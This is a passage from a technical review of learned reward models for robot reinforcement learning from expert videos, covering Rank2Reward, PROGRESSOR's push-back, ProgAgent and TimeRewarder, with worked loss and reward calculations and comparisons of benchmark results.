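Rank2Reward had mixed results in later tests by other groups. In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran it on six Meta-World tasks for 1.5 million steps, with its default settings and five training runs. Their own method did better on most of the tasks. Almost all the methods they compared it with failed entirely at opening a door and inserting a peg from the side.

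*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that the discriminator helps. Its method, RTA, uses a vision-language model (a network that processes both images and text) to put shuffled frames in order, then rewards the policy when the predicted order matches the real one. On Meta-World tasks, RTA beat Rank2Reward's ranking when neither had a discriminator, but it did worse than the rewards that included one, even though its ranking model is much larger than Rank2Reward's. Maksyuta and colleagues suggest that these tasks require a lot of exploration and that RTA sometimes gives high scores to plausible movements that do not complete the task.

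The same group tested Rank2Reward on Catrap, a Game Boy puzzle game, with five training runs per level. On levels 2, 4 and 6, it succeeded in 60, 20 and 13 percent of attempts, compared with 50, 7 and 20 percent for training on the success signal alone. Levels 4 and 6 require the player to back out of dead ends, which makes the order of frames harder to learn. RTA reached 100, 72 and 32 percent on the same three levels, so ordering frames can work in this game. Results on the harder levels varied widely between runs, however.

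### Six tasks on a real arm

Yang and colleagues also trained an xArm5, a table-mounted robot arm with five joints, in the real world. The policy received camera images and controlled the position of the gripper. For these tests they replaced DrQ-v2 with a learning algorithm that needs less practice data, and they compared Rank2Reward only with GAIL, whose reward comes from a discriminator alone, with no ranking. Lower numbers in the table are better.

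| Task | Measure | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Final distance to goal, cm | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Pushing | Final distance to goal, cm | 0 | 1.26 |
| Pushing around an obstacle | Steps needed to learn the task | 4,391 | Failed |
| Opening a drawer | Steps needed to learn the task | 6,079 | Failed |
| Sweeping objects off the table | Objects left | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | Steps needed to learn the task | 79 | Failed |

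With Rank2Reward, the robot arm learned even the harder tasks in less than two hours of practice. This is stronger evidence than VIP's real-robot tests offer, because the arm learned by trial and error, without access to the expert's actions. A robot is also unlikely to solve the obstacle and drawer tasks by chance, so guidance before the first success matters most there. On the reaching task, the methods differed by only about a millimeter.

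The table gives one number for each task and method, without showing how much the results varied. The drawing task took so few steps that its step count is hard to compare with the other two. The tests include neither optimal transport, which was the strongest rival on two of the simulated tasks, nor the ranking alone. They support adding a ranking to a discriminator, but they do not show whether a real robot would exploit the ranking without a discriminator.

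### Everyday videos with true and false goals

Yang and colleagues tested the ranking network on everyday human video, using 27,000 clips from Ego4D, or 2.16 million frames at ten frames per second. They trained on 20,000 clips and kept the rest for evaluation. The clips show many activities, so a frame's place in the order depends on what the person is trying to do. The network therefore took the last frame of the clip as input, as a goal image, along with the frame to score.

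Yang and colleagues also changed the discriminator's task, because no robot was practicing. They trained it to tell whether a frame and a goal image came from the same clip. They then scored each of four randomly chosen evaluation clips twice, once with its own goal and once with another clip's goal. The reward generally rose over the clip when the goal was its own, but was lower and did not consistently rise when the goal came from another clip.

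Four clips are a small sample, and the false goals may have scored low because of their backgrounds. Two frames from the same clip usually show the same room, so a discriminator could reject a false goal without recognizing the activity. A harder test would use false goals from the same room, such as an open cupboard when the person is closing it. Yang and colleagues did not train a robot with this version of the reward.

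### What the order of frames leaves out

Rank2Reward gives the same label to a pair of neighboring frames and a pair from opposite ends of the video, because the later frame is ranked higher in both. The loss does not account for how much time or work separates the two frames in a pair. Liu and colleagues raise this objection in *TimeRewarder*. They describe Rank2Reward as ordering adjacent frames, although the original training draws any two frames from a video. The objection applies either way.

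Suppose a task has three stages. Scores of 0, 1 and 4 rank them correctly, and so do scores of 0, 3 and 4. Moving from the middle stage to the last raises log p by about 0.30 per step under the first set of scores, but by only 0.03 under the second. The first set therefore gives the robot about ten times as much incentive to finish, even though both sets produce the same ranking.

When the order of two kinds of frames is uncertain, the gap between their scores reflects how reliably the images show which comes later. If one kind comes later in 60 percent of pairs, the best-fitting gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If it comes later in 99 percent of pairs, the gap is 4.6. A drawer sliding open may therefore produce a large gap because the change is easy to see, while aligning a peg with a hole may produce a small one, even if it takes longer and determines whether the task succeeds.

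Even this information disappears for frames whose order is never in doubt. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) shows the difficulty for chatbot preferences, where only an infinite gap can match a training label that makes one option certain to win. In a video, the later frame always wins, so the network can keep lowering its loss by spreading clearly different frames farther apart. The gaps then depend partly on how long training lasts and how flexible the network is. Longer training can also push more of the later frames into the flat part of log p, where further progress adds almost no reward.

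Ignoring elapsed time also has an advantage. Yang and colleagues point out that the ranking does not depend on how long it takes to reach a state, so the robot need not match the expert's pace, as it must in TemporalOT. If the expert pauses for five seconds and nothing in the scene changes, the frames from the pause have no recognizable order and should get nearly equal scores, whereas a label based on the frame number would count the pause as progress.

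### One task, one background, one body

Each reward that Yang and colleagues used on robots covers a single task, and they consider it impractical to train a new reward and policy for every task. Ayalew and colleagues call this restriction a key limitation and attribute it to ranking itself, since a frame that comes late in one task may come early in another. The Ego4D version suggests that a goal image could resolve the ambiguity, but the method would then require a picture of the finished task, as VIP does.

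The discriminator has the same weaknesses as the discriminators in GAIfO. Yang and colleagues report that it is sensitive to background changes and moving scenes, and that adversarial training is hard to keep stable. Kim and colleagues add that discriminator-based rewards are prone to mode collapse, in which the policy settles on a narrow part of the expert's behavior. In Rank2Reward, these faults affect the reward even when the ranking is good. For example, different lighting in the expert videos and the robot's practice could lower the reward for every frame, including those where the robot has just opened the drawer.

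The same problem is more severe when the expert videos show a human hand. Every frame of the robot's practice shows a metal gripper, so a discriminator could tell these frames from the expert's by the gripper alone. The ranking network would also have to score frames of a gripper after training only on frames of hands. Yang and colleagues identify this difference between human hands and robot arms as an obstacle to using internet video, and suggest using image representations that transfer across hands and grippers.

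## Placing a frame between start and goal (PROGRESSOR)

Rank2Reward learns which of two frames came later but not how much later, and it needs a new ranking network for every task. PROGRESSOR (Ayalew et al., ICCV 2025) takes a start image, a goal image and the current frame, and predicts how far the current frame is along the way from start to goal. The goal image indicates the task, so a single network can learn from videos of many tasks. Once the robot starts practicing, further training lowers the network's scores for the robot's own rollouts. This step, called push-back, uses no separate discriminator.

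### The label for a middle frame

Training picks a start frame i, a later goal frame g and a frame j between them, all from the same expert video. The label is the fraction of the way from i to g:

δ = |j − i| / |g − i|.

With frame 10 as the start and frame 60 as the goal, the label for frame 35 is 25/50, or 0.5. Moving the start to frame 30 and the goal to frame 50 changes the label to 5/20, or 0.25. Each triplet of frames is a separate example, so a 100-frame video supplies 161,700 of them.

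The label reflects the spacing of the frames as well as their order. If the start is frame 10 and the goal is frame 60, frame 20 gets 0.2 and frame 35 gets 0.5. The frame rate doesn't affect the label. Keeping only every fifth frame would renumber frames 10, 35 and 60 as 2, 7 and 12, and the middle frame would still get 0.5.

VIP's distance between two images is the same in both directions, but PROGRESSOR can score a change differently depending on which image is the start and which is the goal. Its training makes little use of this ability because every triplet is in chronological order, so the network gets no examples of lost progress unless someone adds reversed triplets. Ayalew and colleagues also assume that experts advance steadily, which makes the method a poor fit for cyclic tasks such as stirring.

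### A prediction with a margin of error

In real videos, the camera moves and people repeat actions, so even a good network cannot always determine how far a task has advanced. PROGRESSOR therefore predicts a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose mean μ is the estimated progress and whose standard deviation σ measures the uncertainty. An image network turns each of the three images into 128 numbers, and further layers combine these numbers to produce μ and σ.

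The training target is also a Gaussian. Its mean is the label δ, and its standard deviation is

s = max(1/(g − i), ε),

where 1/(g − i) is one frame's share of the stretch and ε is a minimum width. For frames 10, 35 and 60, s is 1/50 = 0.02, assuming that ε is smaller than that.

The minimum width matters for long stretches of video. Training uses stretches of up to 2,000 frames, where one frame is 0.0005 of the length. If the predicted and label widths were both 0.0005, a prediction that missed the label by 0.01 would have a loss of 200. With a minimum of 0.05 for both widths, the same miss would have a loss of 0.02. Ayalew and colleagues found that the minimum made training more robust.

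The loss is the KL divergence from the target to the prediction. For two Gaussians it has an exact formula:

loss = log(σ/s) + [s² + (δ − μ)²]/(2σ²) − ½.

The table applies it to four possible predictions for the example triplet. The last column gives the reward for each prediction, computed with the formula in the next section.

| Predicted mean μ | Predicted σ | Loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
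| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 12.5 | 1.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.63 | 0.95 |

An error in the predicted mean raises the loss far more when the predicted σ is small. When the mean is off by 0.10, the loss is lowest at a σ of about 0.10, so the network learns to predict a σ about as large as its typical error.

### Paying for progress and certainty

Ayalew and colleagues turn the prediction into a reward by subtracting 0.4 times its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is:

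r = μ − 0.4 · H, where H = ½ log(2πeσ²), or about 1.42 + log σ.

When σ is below 0.24, a Gaussian's entropy is negative, so subtracting it increases the reward. For the example triplet, a perfect prediction has an entropy of −2.49, so the reward is 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.50. If the mean is right but σ is 0.10, the reward is only 0.85.

The entropy term discourages the policy from going where the network is uncertain, but it can also penalize progress. Halving σ adds 0.28 to the reward, as much as completing 28 percent of the task. Suppose a robot holds its gripper above a drawer handle, and the network places this frame at 0.3 with a σ of 0.02, for a reward of 1.30. When the robot grasps the handle, the gripper blocks the camera's view of it, and the network places the new frame at 0.5 with a σ of 0.10. The reward falls to 0.85, even though the robot is closer to opening the drawer.

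PROGRESSOR's reward is also a level reward, and it is positive for most confident predictions. If episodes end at success, a robot could therefore collect more total reward by staying just short of the goal than by reaching it.

### Push-back

Like Rank2Reward's ranking, PROGRESSOR's scores can be too high in scenes that no expert video contains. Push-back lowers these scores during practice. At regular intervals, the network trains on triplets of frames from recent rollouts and on expert videos, whose labels do not change. If the network's current mean for a rollout triplet is μ, its target is a Gaussian with mean 0.9μ and standard deviation 1/(g − i). This target stays fixed during the update, so the network can reduce its loss only by changing its prediction.

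Repeated push-back compounds because each new target is 90 percent of a score that earlier updates have already lowered. The table shows how a score of 0.8 falls if the network reaches its target each time.

| Push-back updates | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.10 |

In practice, one update covers only part of the distance, so the decline is slower. But the target does not depend on how well the robot did, so a rollout in which it opened the drawer is treated the same as one in which it missed the handle.

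Expert videos can limit the decline if the robot's frames are identical to the expert's. Suppose the same triplet appears equally often in both. The expert label pulls its score, μ, towards 0.8, while push-back pulls it towards 0.9μ. They balance when 0.8 − μ = μ − 0.9μ, or μ ≈ 0.73. If every frame lost the same share of its score, later frames would still score higher than earlier ones, and the policy could keep learning.

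However, rollout frames are rarely identical to expert frames, because the drawer may be in a new position or the arm may take a slightly different path. If the network can detect such differences, it can keep the expert frame at 0.8 while the score of a nearly identical rollout frame falls toward zero. GAIfO's discriminator has the same weakness and can reject a robot because of the color of a tablecloth.

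Push-back does the most harm when the policy already behaves like the expert. Recent rollouts are then mostly successful, so push-back lowers the scores of behavior the robot should keep. It also shrinks the incentive to advance. For two frames that initially score 0.2 and 0.8, the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.21 after ten full updates.

The entropy term can partly cancel push-back, because the rollout targets are narrow. If the mean fell from 0.80 to 0.72 while σ shrank from 0.10 to 0.02, the reward would rise from 1.15 to 1.72. Such a sharp narrowing is unlikely while the mean is still far from its target, since the loss favors a σ at least as large as the remaining error. Even so, the mean may have to fall a long way before the reward falls much.

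### Six tasks in Meta-World

Ayalew and colleagues tested PROGRESSOR on six Meta-World tasks: opening a door, opening a drawer, hammering, inserting a peg from the side, picking and placing a puck, and reaching a position. They used Meta-World's scripted policies to record 100 expert videos per task, whereas most of the optimal-transport tests used one to ten. The target object's position changed between episodes.

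The policies trained with DrQ-v2 for 1.5 million steps, with five runs per method. The comparison included Rank2Reward, ROT, TCN, GAIL and SOIL, which trains an inverse dynamics model together with the policy.

Ayalew and colleagues report both the return from Meta-World's handwritten reward and the success rate. PROGRESSOR led on most tasks by both measures, especially early in training. On the drawer and hammer tasks, it needed only 10 percent of the training steps to exceed the other methods' returns. It also did well at opening the door and inserting the peg, the two tasks where almost all the other methods failed.

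Push-back accounted for a good part of this advantage. Without it, PROGRESSOR did noticeably worse on several tasks, especially door opening and hammering. It still beat every other method on drawer opening and reaching, so the three-frame estimator can guide a policy on some tasks without correction during practice.

This result is also relevant to TCN's failure on all six tasks. Ayalew and colleagues attribute that failure to training, which uses only expert videos and does not continue during practice. But PROGRESSOR without push-back never trains on rollouts either. The local minima in TCN's distances are probably another reason.

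There is less evidence for the factor of 0.9. Ayalew and colleagues compared several values on the hammer task, using one random seed, and 0.9 gave the highest return. Their supplement describes a factor of 0 as PROGRESSOR without push-back, but according to the formula, a factor of 0 would pull every rollout score to zero, while a factor of 1 would leave the means unchanged.

On the reaching task, push-back seems to have hurt performance. The policy reached a high success rate within the first 10 percent of training, or about 150,000 steps, and then its return declined. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back kept penalizing the robot after it had begun to behave like the expert. Reaching is the easiest of the six tasks and may be especially prone to this problem. A robot that reaches the target quickly can spend the rest of the episode there, so that most of the push-back data is frames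 of the arm at the target.

The decline was smaller without push-back, which supports this explanation, though push-back may not be the only cause. Ayalew and colleagues suggest adjusting the factor during training. For example, it could move towards 1 as the robot improves, but the training program would then need to detect improvement without relying on the scores that push-back has changed.

During training on expert videos, PROGRESSOR is one reward model for all tasks, as Ayalew and colleagues present it. But once practice begins, push-back changes the network in response to one policy's mistakes, so policies that train separately end up with different versions of it.

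### Kitchen videos and failed demonstrations

A second study tested whether PROGRESSOR could learn from videos of people and then estimate progress in recordings of a real robot. Like VIP's real-robot tests, it involved no trial and error. The policies learned from recorded demonstrations that included the robot's actions. The progress estimator only weighted the recorded moments, and it stayed fixed, without push-back.

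PROGRESSOR trained its estimator on about 1.29 million frames from EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person videos of people working in their kitchens. In some of the training triplets, the current frame was a distractor taken from a different video, and the label was −1. These examples teach the network to give low scores to scenes unrelated to the start and goal images. Unlike push-back, they require no rollouts.

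The robot was a UR5 arm with a three-fingered gripper. Ayalew and colleagues controlled it remotely to record 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks, each lasting about 13 seconds. Half of the demonstrations ended in failure:

| Task | What happened in the 20 failed demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Open drawer | The gripper missed the handle by a few centimeters |
| Close drawer | The gripper missed the drawer by a few centimeters |
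| Push block to a cup | The block stopped halfway |
| Put cup in a box | The gripper missed the cup and stayed there |

The policy was an Action-Chunking Transformer (ACT), a behavior-cloning network that predicts 30 actions at a time, or one second of movement. Plain ACT minimizes the average absolute difference between its actions and the recorded ones, so it copies failures as closely as successes. The reward-weighted version weights each recorded moment's error by exp(0.1 · r), where r is the estimator's reward. The goal image was the last frame of a successful demonstration.

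With equal uncertainty, a frame at full progress has only 11 percent more weight than a frame at zero. A weighting this mild could still have a large effect, perhaps because the error is measured in absolute differences. Suppose that, in nearly identical scenes, 20 demonstrations contain one action and 20 contain another. With equal weights, any action between the two gives the same total error. If the successful demonstrations have 10 percent more weight, copying their action exactly gives the lowest error. With squared differences, the lowest-error action would still be almost halfway between the two.

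Ayalew and colleagues compared PROGRESSOR with VIP and R3M, which they retrained on the same kitchen videos, and with plain ACT. They also included GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model (here, Gemini 1.5 Pro) to estimate the progress shown in shuffled frames. They tested each policy with 20 rollouts per task.

Policies that used PROGRESSOR's weights had the highest success rate on average. Their lead was largest on pushing the block and opening the drawer, where all the other methods struggled. GVL did about as well as PROGRESSOR on closing the drawer and placing the cup. VIP and R3M had moderate success on closing the drawer, which Ayalew and colleagues rated as the only easy task, but did much worse on pushing the block and opening the drawer. Plain ACT did poorly, especially on the harder tasks. With 20 rollouts, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about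 11 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

The estimator's scores help explain the result. PROGRESSOR separated successful from failed demonstrations more clearly than the other methods, and its scores for the two diverged at about the point where the robot began to go wrong. This suggests that a progress estimator trained on videos of human hands can carry over to a robot arm, even though the kitchen videos were filmed with a moving camera and the robot's camera was fixed.

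The comparison with VIP and R3M is less clear because it also changes the type of reward. PROGRESSOR's weights depend on the level of progress, while the VIP and R3M weights depend on how much closer the robot gets to the goal image in one step. At 30 frames per second, these changes are tiny. If the distance fell by 10 over a 400-frame demonstration, the average step would have a reward of 0.025 and a weight of 1.0025. Weighted training would then be nearly identical to plain ACT, even if VIP ranked the frames well. VIP's training does not fix the scale of its distances, so a multiplier larger than 0.1 might have suited it better.

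All the failures were near misses that people had recorded on purpose, so the study is an easier test of a progress estimator than real use. It also provides no evidence about whether push-back would work with human videos. The network could distinguish the robot's rollouts from the expert videos by the gripper alone, as Rank2Reward's discriminator could, and lower its scores for both good and bad rollouts.

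### Learning tasks in sequence (ProgAgent)

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) adapts PROGRESSOR to a robot that must learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. It keeps the three-frame estimator and its KL loss, but uses potential-based shaping as the reward, with the predicted mean as the potential. It also changes push-back to move rollout predictions towards a wide Gaussian centered on zero. Zero is a harsher target than 90 percent of the current score, but a wide target pulls the mean only weakly. To reduce forgetting, ProgAgent replays stored experience from earlier tasks and penalizes changes to the network weights that mattered most for them.

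In simulation, ProgAgent learned to press a button, open a door and close a window, in that order. Its average success rate across tasks was 74.1 percent, compared with 50.2 percent for Rank2Reward and 73.1 percent for an agent that retrained on all its past data. ProgAgent also has protections against forgetting, so its lead over Rank2Reward can't be attributed to the reward alone. An ablation gives clearer evidence of the reward's effect, since removing push-back substantially lowered both the average success rate and the success rate on the last task. Tan, Adineera and Kim warn that the strength of push-back needs careful tuning for each set of tasks.

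## Predicting the time between two frames (TimeRewarder)

PROGRESSOR needs a picture of the goal, and its training contains no examples of lost progress. TimeRewarder, which Liu and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, needs no goal image and creates examples of lost progress by reversing the expert videos. Its network receives two frames and predicts the time between them, as a negative number if the second frame is the earlier one. During practice, the robot's reward for each step is the network's prediction for the frames before and after that step.

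### A signed label for every pair

For frames u and v of an expert video with T frames, the label is

d(u, v) = (v − u)/(T − 1).

The label is 1 for the first frame followed by the last, and −1 for the reverse order. In a 100-frame video, the label for frame 30 followed by frame 60 is 30/99, or about 0.30, and swapping the frames makes it about −0.30.

An image network initialized with CLIP's weights turns each of the two frames into 512 numbers. A single linear layer predicts the time between them from the combined 1,024 numbers. The network needs no goal image because it learns only one task. Liu and colleagues released ten models, one for each of their Meta-World tasks.

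### The reward for a step

Writing F for the network's prediction, the reward is

r = F(current frame, next frame) + α · success signal.

A robot moving at the expert's pace through a 100-step task earns about 0.01 per step from the first term, or 1 in total. This term resembles a difference reward, but the network predicts the difference directly instead of subtracting one progress score from another.

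The weight α keeps the success signal on a similar scale to the progress reward. Liu and colleagues set it to ten times the highest progress reward in roughly the first 100 rollouts, and found that other values made little difference. TimeRewarder beat the other methods on nine of ten Meta-World tasks when it used the success signal. Without that signal, the robots learned parts of the tasks but completed none within 200,000 steps of practice.

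Liu and colleagues tested each part of the design by removing it and training policies again, with eight runs per version.

### Reversed pairs as stand-ins for failure

Expert videos of the basketball task never show the robot losing the ball, but playing them backwards shows the ball leaving the basket and returning to the table. Liu and colleagues train the network on pairs of frames in both orders so that it learns what losing progress looks like. They expect it to give low or negative scores to stalls and mistakes during practice, even though the expert videos contain none.

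When Liu and colleagues removed the reversed pairs and had the network predict only values from 0 to 1, performance dropped sharply on basketball and on stick-push, where the robot pushes a kettle with a stick. They attribute the drop to the network scoring failed grasps, which are common in both tasks, as partial success. The change may also have hurt performance because a robot can collect reward by moving back and forth if no step can earn a negative reward.

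Liu and colleagues also added reversed examples to PROGRESSOR, which then did noticeably better at closing a window and opening a drawer but still did much worse than TimeRewarder on basketball and stick-push. They blame the way PROGRESSOR measures lost progress, which depends on how close the start frame is to the goal. If frame 35 is the start and frame 60 is the goal, frame 10 has a label of −1. If the start is frame 58 instead, frame 10 has a label of −24, whereas TimeRewarder's labels never go below −1.

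However, reversed videos poorly imitate many real failures. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out about rewound videos in general that a dropped object falls forward in time. An expert video of lifting a ball, played backwards, shows the gripper gently lowering the ball rather than the ball slipping out.

In *ProgressFlip*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained TimeRewarder on their own four simulated and two real tasks, then tested it on recordings in which a person took over from a failing robot. The rank correlation between its predicted progress and the time order of frames, called value-order correlation (VOC), was 0.97 in simulation and 0.998 on real robots. But on a measure of failure detection where 50 is chance, it scored only 51.7 in simulation and 49.2 on real robots. It was better at judging whole rollouts, separating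 successes from failures with 84.3 and 79.7 percent accuracy, respectively.

These tasks are harder for TimeRewarder than Meta-World. The real-robot tasks last more than two minutes, or over 2,600 frames, so the label for one step is less than 0.0004. TimeRewarder also used one camera, while Gu and colleagues' own model used three. But STEAM, another method that learns from reversed expert pairs, had three cameras and scored only 51.8 for failure detection in simulation and 55.4 on real robots. Gu and colleagues' model, which also trains on real failures from the moments before a person intervened, scored 65.3 and 69.8. Reversed pairs seem to help a network recognize that a rollout went badly overall, but not identify when it went wrong.

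### More training on short gaps

The reward depends on neighboring frames, but only 2 percent of the pairs in a 100-frame video are neighbors. TimeRewarder therefore first chooses the gap Δ between two frames, with probability proportional to 1/Δ, and then picks a pair with that gap.

| Gap in a 100-frame video | All pairs equally likely | Probability proportional to 1/Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 2% | 19% |
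| 1 to 10 frames | 19% | 57% |
| 50 frames or more | 26% | 13% |

Long gaps remain useful because neighboring frames look almost identical. Frames that are far apart show more clearly which changes in the image accompany progress.

With uniform sampling, performance fell on stick-push and on opening a window, which both require precise contact at a particular moment. Liu and colleagues suggest that, without extra training on short gaps, the network has trouble detecting the small image changes that matter at that moment.

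### Twenty bins instead of one number

To predict d, TimeRewarder divides the range from −1 to 1 into 20 bins, each 0.1 wide, and assigns a probability to each bin. The training target, called two-hot, splits its weight between the two bins nearest the true value of d, with more weight on the nearer one.

For neighboring frames in a 100-frame video, the label is 1/99, or 0.0101. If each bin stands for its midpoint, the two nearest bins are at −0.05 and 0.05. The weight on the upper bin is (0.0101 + 0.05)/0.1 = 0.60, and the weight on the lower bin is 0.40. Averaging the midpoints with these weights gives 0.60 × 0.05 − 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.01, which matches the label up to rounding. TimeRewarder computes the reward with the same kind of average, using the network's probabilities as the weights.

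| Frames, in order | Label | Lower bin and weight | Upper bin and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 31 | 0.01 | −0.05: 0.40 | 0.05: 0.60 |
| 31, 30 | −0.01 | −0.05: 0.60 | 0.05: 0.40 |
| 30, 60 | 0.30 | 0.25: 0.47 | 0.35: 0.53 |
| 90, 20 | −0.71 | −0.75: 0.57 | −0.65: 0.43 |

The paper does not specify where each bin's value lies within the bin, but spacing 20 values evenly from −1 to 1 gives almost the same weights for neighboring frames.

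A bin is about ten times as wide as one step of progress, so the reward depends on small differences in probability. The upper bin gets 60 percent for a step forward, 50 percent for standing still and 40 percent for a step back. If the network gives the upper bin 70 percent instead of 60 for a normal step forward, the reward for that step doubles.

Predicting d directly, without bins, greatly reduced performance on basketball and on disassemble, where the robot lifts a ring off a peg. In both tasks, a long approach precedes a brief decisive move. Liu and colleagues explain that direct prediction smooths over this move and fails to distinguish success from near-success, while bins keep the boundary sharp. But the labels contain no such boundary, because the step that lifts the ring is worth 0.01 like any other. Any extra sharpness must come from how the network learns and generalizes. The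 number of bins had little effect on performance.

*Stop Regressing* (2024) used two-hot targets to train value functions for reinforcement learning, and they did worse than both direct prediction and targets that spread weight over more bins. The result may not carry over to TimeRewarder, because a value function is trained partly on its own changing predictions, while TimeRewarder's labels are fixed. But it is a reason to try wider targets in TimeRewarder too.

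### Scoring frames instead of pairs

Liu and colleagues also tried three ways of giving each frame its own progress score. In all three, the reward was the change in score from one frame to the next.

The first version compares every frame with the first frame of the video and predicts progress from 0 to 1. The first frame shows where the objects started, which a goal image from another video may not show. The second version takes a single frame and predicts its position in the video, also from 0 to 1. The third takes 32 shuffled frames and predicts where each one belongs, an idea from GVL.

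TimeRewarder did better than all three. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the first two to their limited ability to represent time. They also found that putting shuffled frames back in order added complexity without consistent gains.

Errors in the scores may be another reason. One step changes the score by only about 0.01, but if two frame scores each have a typical error of 0.02, and the errors are independent, their difference has a typical error of 0.028. A network that receives both frames can detect changes between them directly. The first two versions also have no negative labels, so their results do not isolate the benefit of scoring pairs.

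### Loops that could earn reward

Scoring pairs directly has a theoretical weakness. The argument for it is based only on the form of the reward, because Liu and colleagues do not report any robot that exploited it.

Without discounting, differences of a single potential cancel when a robot leaves a state and later returns to it, but scores for pairs of frames may not. For example, if the network scores the move from A to B at 0.02, from B to C at 0.02, and from C back to A at −0.03, the robot earns 0.01 every time it goes around the loop.

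Training on reversed pairs does not rule this out. Even if swapping two frames exactly flipped the sign of their score, going around the loop one way would still earn 0.01, and going around the other way would lose 0.01.

*ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents that work with images, proves that only differences of a single potential avoid the problem completely. The paper applies the proof to progress values between 0 and 1, but the proof works for any set of states. Suppose the rewards around every loop add up to zero. Choose any reference state, call it 0, and define h(x) = F(0, x).

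- The loop from 0 to x and back gives F(x, 0) = −h(x).
- The loop from 0 to x to y and back to 0 gives h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0.

It follows that F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x), which is a difference of the potential h.

TimeRewarder's labels have this form within each expert video, so a network that fitted them perfectly would have no profitable loops there. In unfamiliar scenes, prediction errors could create profitable loops. Standing still is the shortest possible loop, and training never includes a pair with a gap of zero. The score for two identical frames should still be near zero, because nearly identical frames have labels of 0.01 and −0.01 about equally often. But if the network gave the upper bin a probability of 52 percent instead of 50, standing still would earn 0.002 per step. Over a 500-step episode, the total would be 1.0, equal to the progress reward for a whole task.

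A longer loop could earn more. Suppose a robot lifts a ball in ten steps, earning 0.01 for each, and then drops it back to where it started in one step. The drop should score −0.10. If the network scores it −0.06, each round earns a net 0.04, and the 45 rounds that fit into a 500-step episode earn 1.8.

Discounting makes this loop less attractive. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Liu and colleagues used, the 45 rounds are worth 0.39, while finishing the task in 100 steps is worth 0.63 even without the success signal. The loop would still be worth slightly more than finishing, 0.65, if the network scored the drop at only −0.03. The success signal makes finishing more valuable, but the robot has to succeed before it can learn this, so loops that gain reward would do the most harm before the first success.

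The bins help make such loops possible. If TimeRewarder's linear layer produced a single number, that number would be a sum g(x) + h(y), where g depends only on the first frame and h only on the second. If swapping the frames always flipped the sign of the score, g would have to equal −h, and the rewards around every loop would cancel. TimeRewarder instead turns the outputs for 20 bins into probabilities, so the score is no longer a sum of this form. But the bins also improved performance on basketball and disassemble, so removing them could do more harm than good.

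A model can avoid the problem by predicting a single potential. *RynnValue* (2026) predicts how much time is left in a task and uses the negative of that time as the potential. If its estimate is the same when the robot returns to a state, the differences in potential cancel. With discounting, plain differences leave a small remainder. At a discount factor of 0.99, gaining 0.10 and losing it one step later leaves a net gain of 0.001. Strict shaping removes this remainder too, because it guarantees that no cycle of states brings a net benefit (Wiewiora, 2003).

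The three versions that scored frames instead of pairs did worse than TimeRewarder, although they also based their rewards on differences. In those tests, scoring single steps accurately probably mattered more than having the rewards around a loop cancel. Researchers could measure how far the rewards are from canceling by choosing frames from failed rollouts, scoring each move around a loop and adding the scores. Liang and colleagues recommend checking for this problem in models that compare pairs directly, among which they include TimeRewarder.

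## How the methods compare and what the tests measure

Most comparisons so far come from researchers who tested their own method against a few others, each on a different set of tasks. Liu and colleagues tested GAIfO, plain optimal transport, ADS, VIP, Rank2Reward, PROGRESSOR and TimeRewarder under the same conditions. Their study is the most direct evidence about which reward trains a robot best, although several of its conditions favor TimeRewarder.

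### Seven rewards on ten tasks

The study covers ten Meta-World tasks. In six, the robot opens a door, a drawer or a window, closes a window, presses a button or pulls a lever. In the other four, it slides a plate into a goal, pushes a kettle with a stick, lifts a ring off a peg or puts a ball in a basket. Each method had 100 expert videos per task, recorded from Meta-World's scripted policies. DrQ-v2 then trained policies for 200,000 steps, with eight runs of each method on each task. The reward was always the method's learned reward plus a success signal.

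TimeRewarder had the highest final success rate and learned fastest on nine of the ten tasks. Its success rate was nearly perfect on nine tasks. Liu and colleagues tested two more transport methods, TemporalOT and ORCA, on four of the tasks.

| Method | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TimeRewarder | 10 | Best on nine |
| VIP | 10 | Worse than TimeRewarder on all ten |
| PROGRESSOR | 10 | Worse than TimeRewarder on at least nine, and weak on basketball and stick-push |
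| Rank2Reward, GAIfO | 10 | Worse than TimeRewarder on at least nine |
| Plain optimal transport, ADS | 10 | Poor |
| TemporalOT | 4 | No better than plain optimal transport or ADS |
| ORCA | 4 | Sometimes better than ADS, but very uneven across tasks |

A better image network does not explain TimeRewarder's lead, since VIP, Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR used the same CLIP network. Giving VIP its usual ResNet instead improved its results on some tasks and worsened them on others, but VIP never matched TimeRewarder. On three tasks, Liu and colleagues also trained the image networks of TimeRewarder, Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR from scratch. All three methods did worse, and TimeRewarder stayed ahead.

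On nine tasks, TimeRewarder also beat Meta-World's hand-written reward, which researchers often treat as an upper limit. Liu and colleagues suggest that this reward gives the robot too little guidance before it touches the object. But Meta-World has two sets of hand-written formulas that differ greatly in quality, so a method that beats one set may not beat the other.

### How much the success signal contributes

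Liu and colleagues repeated the ten tasks using only the learned rewards, without the success signal. They report that no run succeeded, but this may refer only to BCO, an additional method they introduce just before that statement. If it refers to all the methods, TimeRewarder's near-perfect results depend on the success signal, and its own reward mainly helps the robot reach its first success.

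The study has no runs with the success signal alone, so it does not show how much each learned reward adds. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, robots had some success with that signal alone, so some tasks may need little help from a learned reward.

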